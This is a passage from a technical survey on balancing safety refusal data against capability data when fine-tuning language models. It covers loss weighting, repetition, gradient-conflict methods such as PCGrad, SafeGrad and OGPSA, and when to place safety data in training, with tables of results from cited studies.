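where −k is the cosine between the safety and capability gradients. A weight of 10 therefore reduces the remaining safety gradient to a tenth. If that gradient is proportional to the model's error on refusals, the probability of a typical refusal token rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Its log-odds rise by about 2.4, close to the shift of log w in the classifier. Here the shift doesn't fade, because the opposition from capability data prevents the margins from growing indefinitely.

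If nothing opposes the refusals, their probability approaches 1 even without extra weight. Their gradient is then close to zero, and multiplying it by 10 makes little difference. In both cases, the improvement applies to the training refusals and may not carry over to harmful requests of a different kind.

How soon this happens depends on how often the model sees each example. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed training at 51,200 steps and varied the number of different examples, which were long reasoning traces, mostly about mathematics, code and general requests. Token accuracy is the share of training tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct, and the score is an average over three difficult reasoning tests.

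| Passes | Different examples | Token accuracy, Olmo3-7B | Score, Olmo3-7B | Token accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Score, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2 | 76.6% | 15.0 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5 | 91.6% | 33.4 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5 | 97.7% | 37.6 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8 | 100% | 36.2 |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4 | 100% | 30.4 |

Repetition helped a great deal until the models had nearly memorised the examples. After that, Olmo3-7B stopped improving and Qwen3-8B got worse. Token accuracy depended mainly on the number of passes and hardly on the size of the dataset. This is evidence against treating repetition as wasteful in itself. But part of the gain came from learning to finish an answer. Olmo3-7B completed only 24% of its answers after one pass, compared with 89% after 32. This part of the gain would probably be smaller for refusals, because they are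 short.

The benefit of repetition plateaus earlier for other data. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites a report that the gains from repeating mathematics data levelled off at around ten epochs for SmolLM2, a small language model.

Refusals are probably quicker to memorise than reasoning traces because they repeat the same phrases. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, found that distinct pairs of adjacent words made up 4.8% of all such pairs in WildJailbreak's responses, compared with 15.2% in WildGuardMix's and 20.5% in general instruction data. A fine-tuned Llama model also predicted safety responses better on average than general ones, though it predicted some safety responses very poorly. The average safety loss can therefore be close to zero even when the model has not learned a minority of the refusals.

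Liu and colleagues report that false refusals rose from 63% to 84% as safety data grew from 0% to 40% of the examples. This is weak evidence that repetitive refusals cause over-refusal, because a rate of 63% without safety data is implausibly high and the measure is not clearly defined. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite trend with WildJailbreak.

In the running example, ten copies over two epochs give 20 exposures per refusal. Even long reasoning traces were almost fully memorised after that many exposures. Most refusals probably would be too, and raising the factor from 10 to 30 would probably do little except make the model more likely to refuse requests that resemble the training prompts. None of these experiments compared weighted with repeated safety data in a language model, so a developer should test this with short runs.

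### Choosing between weights and copies

Copying safety examples reduces the variation between batches, but too many copies risk memorisation. Combining moderate copying with moderate upweighting is therefore often better than relying heavily on either. Statisticians make a similar compromise when they use weights to correct a biased sample. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, explain that exact weights are correct on average but unstable in small samples. A common remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which adds some bias but improves stability. For example, a power of ½ reduces a weight of 10 to about 3.2.

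Placing a fixed number of safety examples in each batch also reduces the variation. In the running example, putting one safety example in every batch of 64 means each refusal appears about 1.6 times per epoch. Weighting that example by 6.4 then gives safety data 9.2% of the loss weight, the same as with ten copies, but with far less repetition and no batches that lack safety data. The remaining noise comes from which refusal each batch contains.

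These considerations lead to the following procedure.

1. If held-out tests show that safety is too weak, first look for new safety examples. They can cover requests that copies and weights of the old ones can't.
2. If many batches contain no safety data, place a fixed number in each batch or make copies until nearly all batches contain some. Count the total exposures per example, which is copies multiplied by epochs, and be cautious above about ten.
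3. If the safety share of the loss weight is still too low, add a weight of 2 to 4 and compare it with a run that uses copies instead. Higher weights may need a lower learning rate.
4. Apply the same factor to refusals and harmless look-alikes. Increasing only the refusals moves the threshold towards harmless requests.
5. Keep the capability data unless it is redundant or weakens safety, and retest each capability separately.

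A developer has given the safety data too much weight when the safety loss on training examples is close to zero, safety on held-out requests has stopped improving and over-refusal is still rising. All three signs are necessary because a low training loss alone may only mean that the model has learned the refusals well, and over-refusal can rise while safety is still improving, as it generally did in Zhang and colleagues' DataRx experiments. In that case, the developer has to decide whether the safety improvement justifies the increase in over-refusal.

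Developers should measure held-out safety by the model's behaviour on new harmful requests as well as the loss on held-out refusals. In Kopiczko and colleagues' runs, the validation loss kept rising while the test scores improved, so a developer relying on the loss alone would have stopped too early. When all three signs appear, the developer should return to the last factor at which held-out safety was still improving and replace the extra copies with new refusals and look-alikes.

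## Balancing safety and capability gradients

Developers usually set the loss weights and the number of copies of each safety example before training starts. Other methods measure the safety and capability gradients during training and adjust each step. These methods address two separate problems. Gradient imbalance means one gradient is much larger than the other and so determines most of the step. Gradient conflict means the two gradients have a negative inner product, so a small gradient step on one loss raises the other.

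Two examples with two parameters show the difference between imbalance and conflict. If the safety gradient is (0, 1) and the capability gradient is (10, 0), their inner product is zero, so they don't conflict. Their sum, (10, 1), lowers both losses, but only a small part of the step reduces the safety loss. Lengthening the safety gradient would help. If the capability gradient is instead (0.6, −0.8), both gradients have length 1, so there is no imbalance, but they conflict. Their sum is (0.6, 0.2), and the safety loss falls at only a fifth of the speed that the safety gradient alone would give.

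### Balancing gradient lengths with GradNorm

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, dealt with imbalance by changing the loss weights while the model trains. GradNorm repeats four steps.

1. For each source i, compute the length Gᵢ of its weighted gradient, |∇(wᵢLᵢ)|. Average these lengths to get Ḡ.
2. Divide each source's current loss by its loss at the start of training. Then divide that ratio by its average over all sources to get rᵢ. A high rᵢ means that the model is learning source i slowly.
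3. Set the target length for source i to Ḡ·rᵢ^α, where the developer chooses α.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent on Σᵢ |Gᵢ − Ḡ·rᵢ^α|, treating the targets as constants. Rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of sources.

Suppose both weights start at 1, the safety gradient has length 0.2 and the capability gradient has length 2. With α = 0, GradNorm adjusts the weights to make the gradient lengths equal, so the weights move towards 1.82 for safety and 0.18 for capability. Now suppose the safety loss has fallen to 10% of its starting value and the capability loss to 70%. With α = 1, the safety gradient should be a seventh as long as the capability gradient, so the weights move towards 1.18 for safety and 0.82 for capability.

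The choice of α matters a great deal for safety data. With α = 0, GradNorm would keep raising the weight of a well-learned refusal because its gradient is tiny. Chen and colleagues saw a similar problem in an older method that sets each weight in inverse proportion to the loss. As the losses fell, the weights grew too quickly and training deteriorated.

A positive α suits a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. If its safety loss doubles from a low starting value while its capability loss falls to 70% of its starting value, α = 1 makes the target gradient norm for safety 2.9 times the one for capability. GradNorm would respond to forgetting as it happens. This is an extrapolation, because Chen and colleagues tested the method on artificial functions and images. On indoor scenes, it lowered the error on all three tasks compared with equal weights.

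### Gradient imbalance in reinforcement learning

Language models show large gradient imbalances between tasks. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on mixtures of tasks. One mixture combined programming, number puzzles, mathematics and questions about financial tables. Another combined simple arithmetic with two harder sets of mathematics problems. The researchers sampled every task equally often, so dataset size could not cause the imbalance.

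The squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient. For simple arithmetic, the squared length was up to 33 times that for the harder problems. The arithmetic gradient was therefore up to 5.7 times as long, as if the model had trained on arithmetic with a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high.

Tasks with larger gradients did not always gain more. Wu and colleagues measured the gain as the rise in training reward around a given step. Programming had the largest gradients on Qwen2.5-7B but some of the smallest gains, and arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. They then sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, while keeping each task's share at 10% or more. Average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.7 points in five of six comparisons and rose by 0.9 points in the sixth.

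Neither response length nor average reward explained the differences between tasks. Within a single task, however, larger gradients tended to go with larger gains. This suggests comparing the safety gradient with its own earlier values, because its size relative to the mathematics gradient is a poor indicator of how much the model still has to learn about refusing.

Wu and colleagues included no safety task and left open whether the same imbalance occurs in SFT. Measurements by Bach and colleagues suggest it can, at least between examples. In the Dolly instructions, gradient length averaged 16.8 in the group with the longest gradients and 1.35 in the group with the shortest.

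### Removing conflict by projection

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed PCGrad, which changes the direction of conflicting gradients. If the inner product gᵢ·gⱼ is negative, PCGrad replaces gᵢ with

gᵢ′ = gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / |gⱼ|²) gⱼ

PCGrad removes the part of gᵢ that points against gⱼ, which leaves the new gᵢ at right angles to gⱼ. It does the same to gⱼ, using the original gᵢ, and adds the results. If the inner product of gᵢ and gⱼ is zero or positive, it leaves both gradients unchanged.

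Take a safety gradient gₛ = (1, 1) and a capability gradient g_c = (2, −6).

1. The inner product is 2 − 6 = −4, so the gradients conflict.
2. The squared length of gₛ is 2. The projected capability gradient is (2, −6) + (4/2)(1, 1) = (4, −4), whose inner product with gₛ is zero.
3. The squared length of g_c is 40. The projected safety gradient is (1, 1) + (4/40)(2, −6) = (1.2, 0.4).

The table shows how much each loss falls, to first order, per unit of learning rate. This is the inner product of the step with that loss's original gradient.

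| Step | Direction | Fall in safety loss | Fall in capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, −5) | −2 (a rise) | 36 |
| Project the capability gradient only | (5, −3) | 2 | 28 |
| Project both (PCGrad) | (5.2, −3.6) | 1.6 | 32 |

Projecting only the capability gradient restores the full effect of the safety gradient, at the cost of about a fifth of the progress on capability. It is equivalent to giving the safety data a weight that changes at every step. If −k is the cosine between the gradients, the combined step is

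g_c′ + gₛ = g_c + (1 + k|g_c| / |gₛ|) gₛ

The weight is 3 in the example and would be 1 if there were no conflict. It rises when the conflict is stronger or the safety gradient is shorter. But a short safety gradient may be mostly noise from the few safety examples in the batch, in which case the projection protects a nearly random direction.

Conflict between gradients is not harmful in itself, because their plain sum still gives the direction that lowers the total loss fastest, to a first approximation. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict causes trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature. The larger gradient then dominates the update, which helps its own task less and hurts the other task more than expected from the gradients alone.

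They prove that one PCGrad step gives a total loss no higher than a plain step under certain conditions. One is that the cosine is no greater than

−2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²)

For the theorem to apply, one gradient would have to be about 40 times as long as the other at a cosine of −0.05, or about 12 times as long at −0.16. The curvature and the learning rate must also be high enough. However, the theorem concerns the total loss, and a developer may accept a slightly higher total loss to preserve refusals.

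PCGrad becomes harder to justify as the number of sources grows. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, and that in practice it works well only when projecting the gradients in random order. Grouping a mixture into one safety source and one capability source avoids the ordering problem, but can hide a small source that conflicts strongly with safety.

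### SafeGrad on partly harmful data

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, applied projection to the case of a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, which may include harmful examples. In the main experiments, the customer supplied 1,000 examples, a mix of sentiment classification and answers to harmful requests, and the company had 100 safety examples of its own. Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B-IT with LoRA for ten epochs.

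At each step, SafeGrad computes one gradient on a batch of customer data and another on a batch of safety data. If the two gradients conflict, it projects only the customer gradient. It then adds ρ times the safety gradient, with ρ normally set to 1.

SafeGrad also replaces the usual loss on the safety data with the average of KL(P₀ ‖ P), where P₀ is the next-token distribution of the original chat model and P is that of the model in training. At each position, ordinary SFT rewards only the token that appears in the written refusal, while this loss compares the probabilities of all possible tokens. It can preserve the original model's behaviour but cannot make the new model safer than the original, so it does not suit training from a base model.

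The table gives harmful compliance, which is how often a safety classifier flagged responses to 1,000 harmful requests as unsafe. Lisa alternates training between the two datasets. Restoring the safety prompt, a method from Lyu and colleagues, means fine-tuning without a safety instruction and adding one at test time.

| Harmful share of customer data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
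| No safety data | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 26.8% | 36.5% | 43.3% | 44.5% |
| Safety data mixed in | 3.1% | 16.7% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| Safety prompt restored | 3.7% | 7.3% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 19.7% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |

Harmful compliance stayed near 4% with SafeGrad but rose from 3.1% to 37.5% with plain mixing. Accuracy on the customer's task averaged 93.7% with SafeGrad, compared with 94.3% without any safety data. On two other models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, harmful compliance averaged 2.9% and 5.8% with SafeGrad and over 30% with plain mixing.

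Yi and colleagues also measured how the conflict grew with the harmful share.

| Harmful share of customer data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between customer and safety gradients | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

Even a cosine of −0.05 between the safety and customer gradients can explain why mixing failed. With ten customer examples for every safety example, by the earlier formula for opposing gradients, the safety gradient gets stuck at half the length of the customer gradient. The model would then be far from refusing reliably.

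On harmless data, the cosine between the safety and capability gradients was 0.02, so on average there was nothing to project. A rule that acts only when the gradients conflict therefore does little against dilution by benign data. The closest test in the main results is the run with 5% harmful data, where mixing did as well as SafeGrad. Harmless data can weaken refusals even without a clear conflict, as Guo and colleagues found with Alpaca. SafeGrad might still help there, but through its safety batches and KL loss.

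Those two features also make it hard to tell how much projection contributed to the main results. The 100 safety examples made up 9% of the plain mixture. SafeGrad adds a full safety gradient at every step, which gives safety half of the total weight before any projection. With 20% harmful data, compliance was 32.7% with mixing, 11.7% with SafeGrad and the ordinary SFT loss, and 4.4% with SafeGrad and the KL loss. Two things changed between mixing and the first SafeGrad result: projection was added and the safety weight became much larger. Lisa also gives safety data its own training steps and did worse, so the larger weight is probably not the whole explanation. A run with the same safety batches and loss but no projection would isolate the effect of projection.

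The KL loss reduced the number of safety examples needed. With only 10 examples, harmful compliance was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with the SFT loss. Using more than 20 examples brought no further improvement. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 100 lowered harmful compliance by only one point, from 4.4% to 3.4%, and lowered accuracy by about one point.

These results are a limited guide to composing a mixture because Yi and colleagues did not measure over-refusal and drew repeatedly on a safety set of only 100 examples. If safety batches were as large as the customer's batches of 10, the model trained on each safety example about 100 times.

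### What a whole-model cosine can hide

A cosine near zero is weak evidence that two gradients are unrelated, because almost any two vectors are nearly at right angles in a space with billions of dimensions. Bach and colleagues compared the gradients of training examples with the direction from a chat model back to its pretrained version. Over all parameters, the cosines were about 0.006 even where they found a real relationship. They therefore restricted the calculation to the 1,000 parameters that safety and instruction training had changed most. In one part of the last layer of a small Qwen model, this raised the average cosine for examples with long gradients from 0.029 to 0.119. The correlation between gradient length and cosine was similar with and without the restriction, so the restriction mainly made the numbers easier to read.

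Noise makes the problem worse, because a gradient from a small batch is partly random. A developer can estimate the effect of noise by splitting each dataset in half and computing the cosine between the two halves' gradients. If this cosine is 0.1 for the safety data and 0.2 for the capability data, noise multiplies the cosine between the safety and capability gradients by √(0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.14. A measured cosine of −0.02 would then imply a true cosine of about −0.14.

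Conflict in one part of the network can also cancel out against agreement elsewhere. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for conflict in individual attention heads. These are small units, each of which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. Cai and colleagues studied the reverse of the usual problem, which is safety training that damages other skills. For each head h, they computed

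C(h) = ½(1 − cos(gₛ, g_c)) · exp(H_c − Hₛ)

The gradients here cover only that head's parameters. H_c and H_s are percentile ranks between 0 and 1, based on how much general accuracy and refusals change when the head is switched off. A head with a cosine of −0.2, an H_c of 0.9 and an H_s of 0.3 scores 0.6 × 1.82 = 1.09. With a cosine of 0.2 and the ranks swapped, it scores 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22. A high score therefore marks a head that conflicts with safety training and matters more for capability than for refusing.

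They then trained three chat models on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, updating either all heads or only a quarter of them. Capability is the average of four tests of knowledge and mathematics. Safety is the average success in resisting three sets of harmful prompts. Each pair gives capability, then safety.

| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
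| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |
| All, with PCGrad | 59.7 / 89.8 | 74.1 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 58.9 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter, with PCGrad | 64.8 / 89.7 | 74.2 / 80.4 | 36.5 / 65.4 |

On all three models, training only the lowest-conflict heads preserved more capability than training only the highest-conflict ones, which supports the claim that conflict is concentrated in certain heads. But training a random quarter of the heads achieved 74% to 88% of the capability gain over training all heads, so most of the benefit came from changing fewer parameters. On Qwen and Mistral, training fewer heads made the model less safe than training all of them.

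PCGrad preserved a great deal of capability without selecting heads. This may be partly due to the extra data it used, 500 questions from the knowledge test MMLU, to compute its capability gradients. Mistral's MMLU score rose six points above the original model's.

Cai and colleagues examined only one set of parameters in each head and left out the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the model's parameters. They also computed the scores only once, before training, although where the gradients conflict may change as the model trains. Scores computed for one kind of task did not fully carry over to others. A developer can apply the finding by computing separate cosines for each layer and each large capability source, which takes little more compute than a single cosine for the whole model.

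### Projecting the safety gradient instead

SafeGrad protects safety but somewhat reduces performance on the customer's task. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called OGPSA, which instead protects existing skills during a separate stage of safety training.

1. Compute gradients on small reference sets of general data, one for each skill to protect. The main experiments used one set for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and 100 to 200 examples per set were enough.
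2. Turn these gradients into vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, u₁, u₂ and so on. Drop any gradient that adds almost no new direction.
3. Replace the safety gradient with gₛ − Σⱼ (gₛ·uⱼ) uⱼ, and train on that alone.
4. Recompute the reference gradients regularly, every 30 steps for SFT and every 5 for DPO.

In the earlier two-parameter example, the projected safety gradient is (1.2, 0.4). To first order, a step using this gradient lowers the safety loss by 1.6 per unit of learning rate instead of 2 and leaves the capability loss unchanged. Among steps of the same length that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order, it lowers the safety loss the most. Unlike PCGrad, OGPSA removes the overlap even when the gradients agree, so it also rules out steps that would have lowered both losses.

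Sun and colleagues compared it with mixing in general data. They trained on 10,000 safety examples, with or without 10,000 general ones. StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests, and IFEval measures how precisely it follows instructions.

| SFT run | StrongReject, Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B | StrongReject, Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.6 | 67.3 | 44.8 | 64.3 |
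| Safety data only | 97.3 | 57.1 | 90.5 | 57.3 |
| Safety and general data | 71.4 | 58.6 | 70.4 | 53.4 |
| OGPSA | 94.8 | 60.3 | 87.4 | 63.0 |

OGPSA kept most of the safety gain and recovered much of the lost instruction following on Qwen, but less on Llama. Mixing in general data lowered StrongReject scores by 20 to 26 points, even though half of the examples were still safety data. The general examples were much longer, so safety data supplied only about 16% of the tokens, judging by the total input. This may explain much of the drop.

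The headline result is less convincing. Sun and colleagues report that after SFT followed by DPO, the average gain over the original model rose from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama and from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen. This gain is the average relative change across ten tests. Scores on one of them, the factual test SimpleQA, are so low that small changes are large in relative terms. Llama's SimpleQA score rose from 0.28% to 3.28%, which alone adds 15.8 points to the average, more than the whole improvement. On Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points. The IFEval scores are better evidence, since they rose by 14 points on Llama and 12 on Qwen.

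OGPSA protects only the skills in its reference sets. Factual accuracy stayed low when the only reference set was for helpfulness, and instruction following stayed low when it was for truthfulness. The method suits a short safety stage after the model has learned its other skills. It would be risky in a large joint mixture, because it always removes the part of the safety gradient that overlaps with the capability gradient. Sun and colleagues' IFEval scores still showed some loss of capability, because the projection guarantees only that very small steps leave the reference losses unchanged.

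### Tuned fixed weights as an alternative

Since projection amounts to changing the weights at each step, a well-chosen fixed weight might do as well. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, using models that translate English into two languages. They trained with fixed language shares from 10% to 90% and plotted the two losses against each other, which gave a trade-off curve where improving one language makes the other worse. GradNorm, PCGrad and three other specialised methods produced models on that curve but none that improved on it. In most runs, these methods' implied weights hardly changed during training.

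The test with the most uneven data, which had 610,000 English–Romanian sentence pairs and 41 million English–French pairs, most closely resembles a safety mixture. On the training data, the specialised methods again fell on the curve. On new sentences, a fixed split of about 30:70 was best for both languages, while the specialised methods chose nearly equal weights and did significantly worse. Performance on new sentences depended mainly on preventing overfitting to Romanian, so the same problem could arise with a small safety set.

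Xin and colleagues also explain how earlier comparisons may have gone wrong. Trying only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore seem better only because its developers tuned it more carefully than the baseline.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar conclusion without tuning the weights. On image and robot-control tasks, adding the losses matched the specialised methods when the researchers also used standard ways of preventing overfitting and stabilising training. They suggest that the specialised methods work partly by reducing overfitting.

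Newer evidence is more favourable to specialised methods but still supports fixed weights. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) found that equal weights did well on simple pairs of similar tasks but much worse on harder problems. The table gives the average change relative to training a separate model for each task.

| Problem | Equal weights | Chosen fixed weights | Best specialised method |
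|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes | −5.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Properties of molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

The fixed weights nearly matched the best method on all three problems, but Gama and Grassi found them by first running a specialised method and recording the weights it settled on. Searching for them directly would take a lot of compute with many tasks. PCGrad was among the weaker specialised methods, at −8.2% on the digits. The comparison included no language tasks.

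A theoretical objection to fixed weights is that they can't reach every trade-off. Suppose that training could end at three points, with safety and capability losses of (0.1, 1.0), (1.0, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.6). The third is a reasonable compromise, and neither of the others beats it on both losses. But no fixed weights select it, because its weighted loss is 0.6 for any weights that add up to one, and one of the other points always has a lower one. With equal weights, for example, both of the others come to 0.55.

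Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that fixed loss weights can miss parts of the trade-off curve in simple linear networks whose shared layer is too narrow to fit all the tasks. If the layer is wide enough, every task can reach its best loss at once, whatever the weights. In their model, the gaps also require at least three tasks. With two, the trade-off curve is an arc of an ellipse, and fixed weights can reach every point on it.

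It is unclear which case a fine-tuned language model resembles. It has ample capacity for a small safety set, but a single pass over the capability data does not fit all of it. A developer balancing refusals, harmless look-alikes and general data also has three goals, so there may be compromises that fixed weights can't reach. Even if there are, that wouldn't show that projection finds them. Hu and colleagues found more balanced solutions with specialised methods on one real dataset, but their proof covers only the limits of fixed weights.

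None of the fixed-weight studies tested refusals, and the safety experiments did not include the trade-off curve that Xin and colleagues used. Yi and colleagues compared SafeGrad with one plain mixture, and Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with one amount of general data. Neither group tried a range of safety weights without projection, so their results do not show that projection beats a tuned weight.

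### Compute and memory costs

Ordinary training needs only the gradient of the total loss, which one backward pass provides. Most of these methods need a separate gradient for each source. Kurin and colleagues note that time and memory then grow in proportion to the number of sources. The table gives each method's resource use relative to ordinary training. The figures come from different models and hardware, so they are reliable only as comparisons with each method's own baseline.

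| Method | Cost measured | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm, last shared layer only | Training time | 1.05 |
| Separate gradient for each of two languages | Time per step | 2.4 |
| SafeGrad with SFT loss | Memory multiplied by time | 2.0 |
| SafeGrad with KL loss | Memory multiplied by time | 3.8 |
| OGPSA | Training time | 1.6 |
| Mixing in 10,000 general examples | Training time | 2.2 |

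GradNorm adds little compute because Chen and colleagues applied it to only one layer. The KL loss takes a lot of compute because it also requires the original model's probabilities. A developer could reduce this compute by calculating those probabilities once and storing them, since neither the original model nor the safety examples change.

Storing one extra gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. With LoRA, the extra gradient is small because only the added parameters need gradients. Head-level scores require no extra memory during training, but computing them took Cai and colleagues about one minute per head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so scoring all of them would take about 17 hours on one processor.

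Developers could use the extra compute in other ways. Xin and colleagues found that a model with four times as many layers improved results in both languages and trained slightly faster than the original model did with separate gradients. With about the same compute as one SafeGrad run with the KL loss, a developer could make nearly four ordinary runs with different safety weights. Those runs are the better first experiment when the developer controls the mixture. The case for projection is stronger in a fine-tuning service, where the harmful share of each customer's data is unknown and tuning a weight for every customer would be impractical.

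## When to train on safety data, and replaying it later

A developer can train on the same safety examples before fine-tuning, throughout the fine-tuning mixture, in a separate final stage, or as replay in every later stage. None of the experiments below compares all four options with the same safety data, so any comparison has to combine results from different models and training stages.

A simple calculation favours late placement. Suppose each capability step undoes a thousandth of the safety behaviour learned so far. A safety example then keeps 0.999ᵗ of its effect after t further capability steps, which is about 90% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. In a run of 5,000 capability steps, safety data would keep all of its effect if it came at the end, about 20% if it were spread evenly, and almost none if it came first. However, the calculation assumes that safety data changes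 the same features of the model whenever it appears, and experiments on early placement suggest that it doesn't.

### Early exposure

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained models in three stages: pretraining on web text, post-training on a smaller dataset, and fine-tuning on a third dataset that could cause forgetting. They varied how much of the post-training data they mixed into pretraining, from none to all of it. In the second stage, they trained on the same post-training data until its validation loss stopped improving. Most of the models had 135 million parameters, and a smaller set of runs used 1 billion. The data covered music, chemistry and general instructions, and included no safety examples.

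In the main comparison, the models were post-trained on music and then fine-tuned on chemistry. Early exposure hardly changed the music loss right after post-training, but models with more of it forgot less about music after the chemistry stage. The early data made up only 300 million tokens at most, in a pretraining run of about 10 billion. Two models can therefore score the same right after post-training and still differ in how well the behaviour lasts.

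Those models saw more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues also fixed the total at one pass and varied how much of it went into pretraining. Moving data earlier made the immediate music loss worse but improved retention. They conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, although they also describe retention as improving consistently as more data moved into pretraining. Under both descriptions, putting all the data in the later stage gave the best immediate loss but not the best retention.

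Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of each feature is a product uv of one weight from each layer.

1. If the data calls for a feature of strength β, the loss is ½(uv − β)². The gradient is (uv − β)v for u and (uv − β)u for v. When both weights are close to zero, both gradients are too, so a feature that is absent at the start of a stage stays absent.
2. Some features matter only for the post-training data. Pretraining on web text alone never develops them.
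3. If a fraction α of the pretraining data comes from the post-training set, such a feature grows at a rate proportional to αβ. A small α is enough if β is large.
4. Without early exposure, post-training has to lower its loss by changing features that other tasks also use. Later fine-tuning then overwrites those changes.
5. With early exposure, part of the behaviour relies on the specialised features. The later data does not activate them, so it produces no gradient on them and they survive.

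If this account holds for safety, early exposure should protect refusals best against later data that has little to do with them. Mathematics problems rarely involve anything specific to harmful requests, whereas everyday instructions train the model to comply from the first word, and refusing depends on that same choice of how to begin. This is an extrapolation, but it fits Cao and colleagues' finding that Alpaca weakened refusals far more often than GSM8K did.

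### Safety data in pretraining and mid-training

Two experiments have tested adding safety data early in training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The models trained only on text rated safe until the researchers added harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, along with refusals made from the most harmful pages. They introduced this data at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or not at all. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included safety data.

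With ordinary sampling, the models that began these interventions after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. The models that saw only safe text were the least safe before instruction tuning. A later start leaves fewer tokens for safety material, so the amount of safety data cannot explain why a delay helped. The best starting point is less clear after a further epoch on GSM8K, because the main text gives 20% to 60% while the caption of the relevant graph gives 0% or 20%. Earlier starts led to fewer refusals of harmless Alpaca requests.

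Few developers can change pretraining, but some can add a stage between pretraining and SFT, called mid-training. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built such a stage from 185,000 safety and general prompts. For each prompt, the base model wrote a short document setting out the goal, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences and the best response. It then wrote a reasoning trace and an answer based on that document. A larger model filtered the results, leaving about 200 million tokens. The table gives averages over seven safety tests and seven general ones, measured before any SFT.

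| Model | Harmful compliance, base | Harmful compliance, mid-trained | General score, base | General score, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% | 8.4% | 29.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | 6.6% | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 4.9% | 70.3 | 77.1 |

Much of the rise in general scores probably comes from learning to answer in the expected format, which base models do poorly. More relevant here, the mid-trained models largely kept their safety through later SFT on general data alone. As Zhao and colleagues reduced the safety share of the SFT data, the models without mid-training became less safe, while the mid-trained ones stayed stable.

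This comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. When the SFT data contains no safety examples, a model without mid-training has been trained on no dedicated safety data. A fairer control would give both models the same safety examples, one model before SFT and the other during it. The main tests also don't measure over-refusal.

### A mixed run compared with a final stage

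A final safety stage needs little data because no other data competes with it. Guo and colleagues needed at most 50 examples to restore refusals. But the safety stage can damage skills the model learned just before it, as happened to instruction following in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

Concentrating safety data at the end gives the best immediate score, but the three-stage experiments suggest it may also give the least durable behaviour, so a developer who tests only the finished model would overrate a final stage. This matters little if nobody will train the model again. If someone will, a reasonable compromise is to spread the safety data through the mixture and keep part of it for a short final stage, though the evidence for this split comes from music and chemistry.

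### The forgetting law

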